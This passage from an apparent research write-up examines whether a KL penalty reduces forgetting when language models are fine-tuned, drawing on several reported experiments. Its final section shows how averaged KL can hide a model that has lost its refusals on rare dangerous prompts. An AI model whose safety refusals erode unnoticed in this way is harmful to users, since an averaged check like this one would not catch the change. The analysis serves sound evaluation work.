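Riemer and colleagues came close to running the experiment needed. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on five writing tasks and varied the weight of a reverse-KL penalty while holding the learning rate and amount of data fixed. The table shows averages over all models and tasks, with seven training runs for each combination and no replay.

| Penalty weight β | Points forgotten | Gain on new task |
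|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting without reducing the gain. Under-adaptation can't explain that result, so it is good evidence that the penalty itself reduced forgetting in this setting. Under-adaptation may explain part of the further reduction at higher penalty weights. The results don't include KL values, so they don't show whether forgetting fell because KL did.

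Chavan and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same kind of penalty. Besides the financial questions described earlier, they trained Qwen3-8B on science problems with long worked reasoning. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered science accuracy from 81.7% to 75.9%, but raised the average on general benchmarks only from 62.5 to 64.3, far below the original model's 78.0. They did not report KL for these runs either, so the reason is again unclear.

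A penalty's effect can vary with the training data, even for one model. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After training on news stories, the model scored 23.9% on MATH without the penalty and 36.2% with it, close to the 37.2% it scored before fine-tuning, but it learned less of the news with the penalty. On biomedical documents, the penalty slightly lowered the MATH score and erased the entire gain from fine-tuning on the target task.

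Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without its KL penalty and found similar learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. In most other cases GRPO forgot almost nothing, so a penalty had little to prevent. The comparison shows that GRPO forgets less than fine-tuning even without the penalty, but it provides little evidence about whether a penalty would help a method that forgets a lot.

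A decisive experiment would vary only the penalty weight λ and fix the original model, the data, the learning rate and the number of updates. Each run would be measured on target score, forgetting, and KL on held-out inputs from both the new task and the old abilities. If a larger λ lowered both KL and forgetting, and the penalised runs still forgot less than unpenalised runs with the same target score, the penalty would have caused the improvement.

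To show that the penalty reduces forgetting by lowering KL, researchers also need to compare it with another way of lowering KL, such as choosing low-KL training answers, and check whether runs with equal KL forget equally. *A Deafening Silence* applies similar reasoning to weights, counting a group of them as a cause of forgetting only if freezing that group during training reduces forgetting. Freezing the output embeddings of certain tokens reduced forgetting, but freezing the input embeddings of the same tokens changed it by at most 1.5%.

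### Rare behaviours in an average

Even if lower KL does reduce average forgetting, a low average can hide a complete change on rare prompts, as the theory section explained. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help with something dangerous, and the original model refuses 99% of such requests. Model A refuses only 1% of them but behaves exactly like the original on all other prompts. Counting only the choice between refusing and helping, its forward KL on the dangerous prompts is

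0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.5 nats.

Averaged over all prompts, that is only 0.0045 nats. Model B has drifted by 0.01 nats on every prompt, so its average is more than twice as high. Yet a KL of 0.01 on the dangerous prompts means it still refuses at least 96% of them. Anyone who picked the model with the lower average KL would therefore get the one that had stopped refusing.

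KL measured on the new task can miss the change completely. If the fine-tuning data contains only mathematics problems, it includes no dangerous requests, so Model A's measured KL is zero.

A developer also cannot see from an average which abilities are at risk. In the experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning damaged instruction-following, mathematics and programming most, while several other scores barely changed. The damaged skills were the ones that had improved most between the pretrained model and its finished chat version. On three of the four models, a skill's earlier improvement and its later loss had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98. A developer can use this pattern to decide which abilities to test first, but a rare behaviour such as refusal needs its own set of prompts, with results reported separately from the average.
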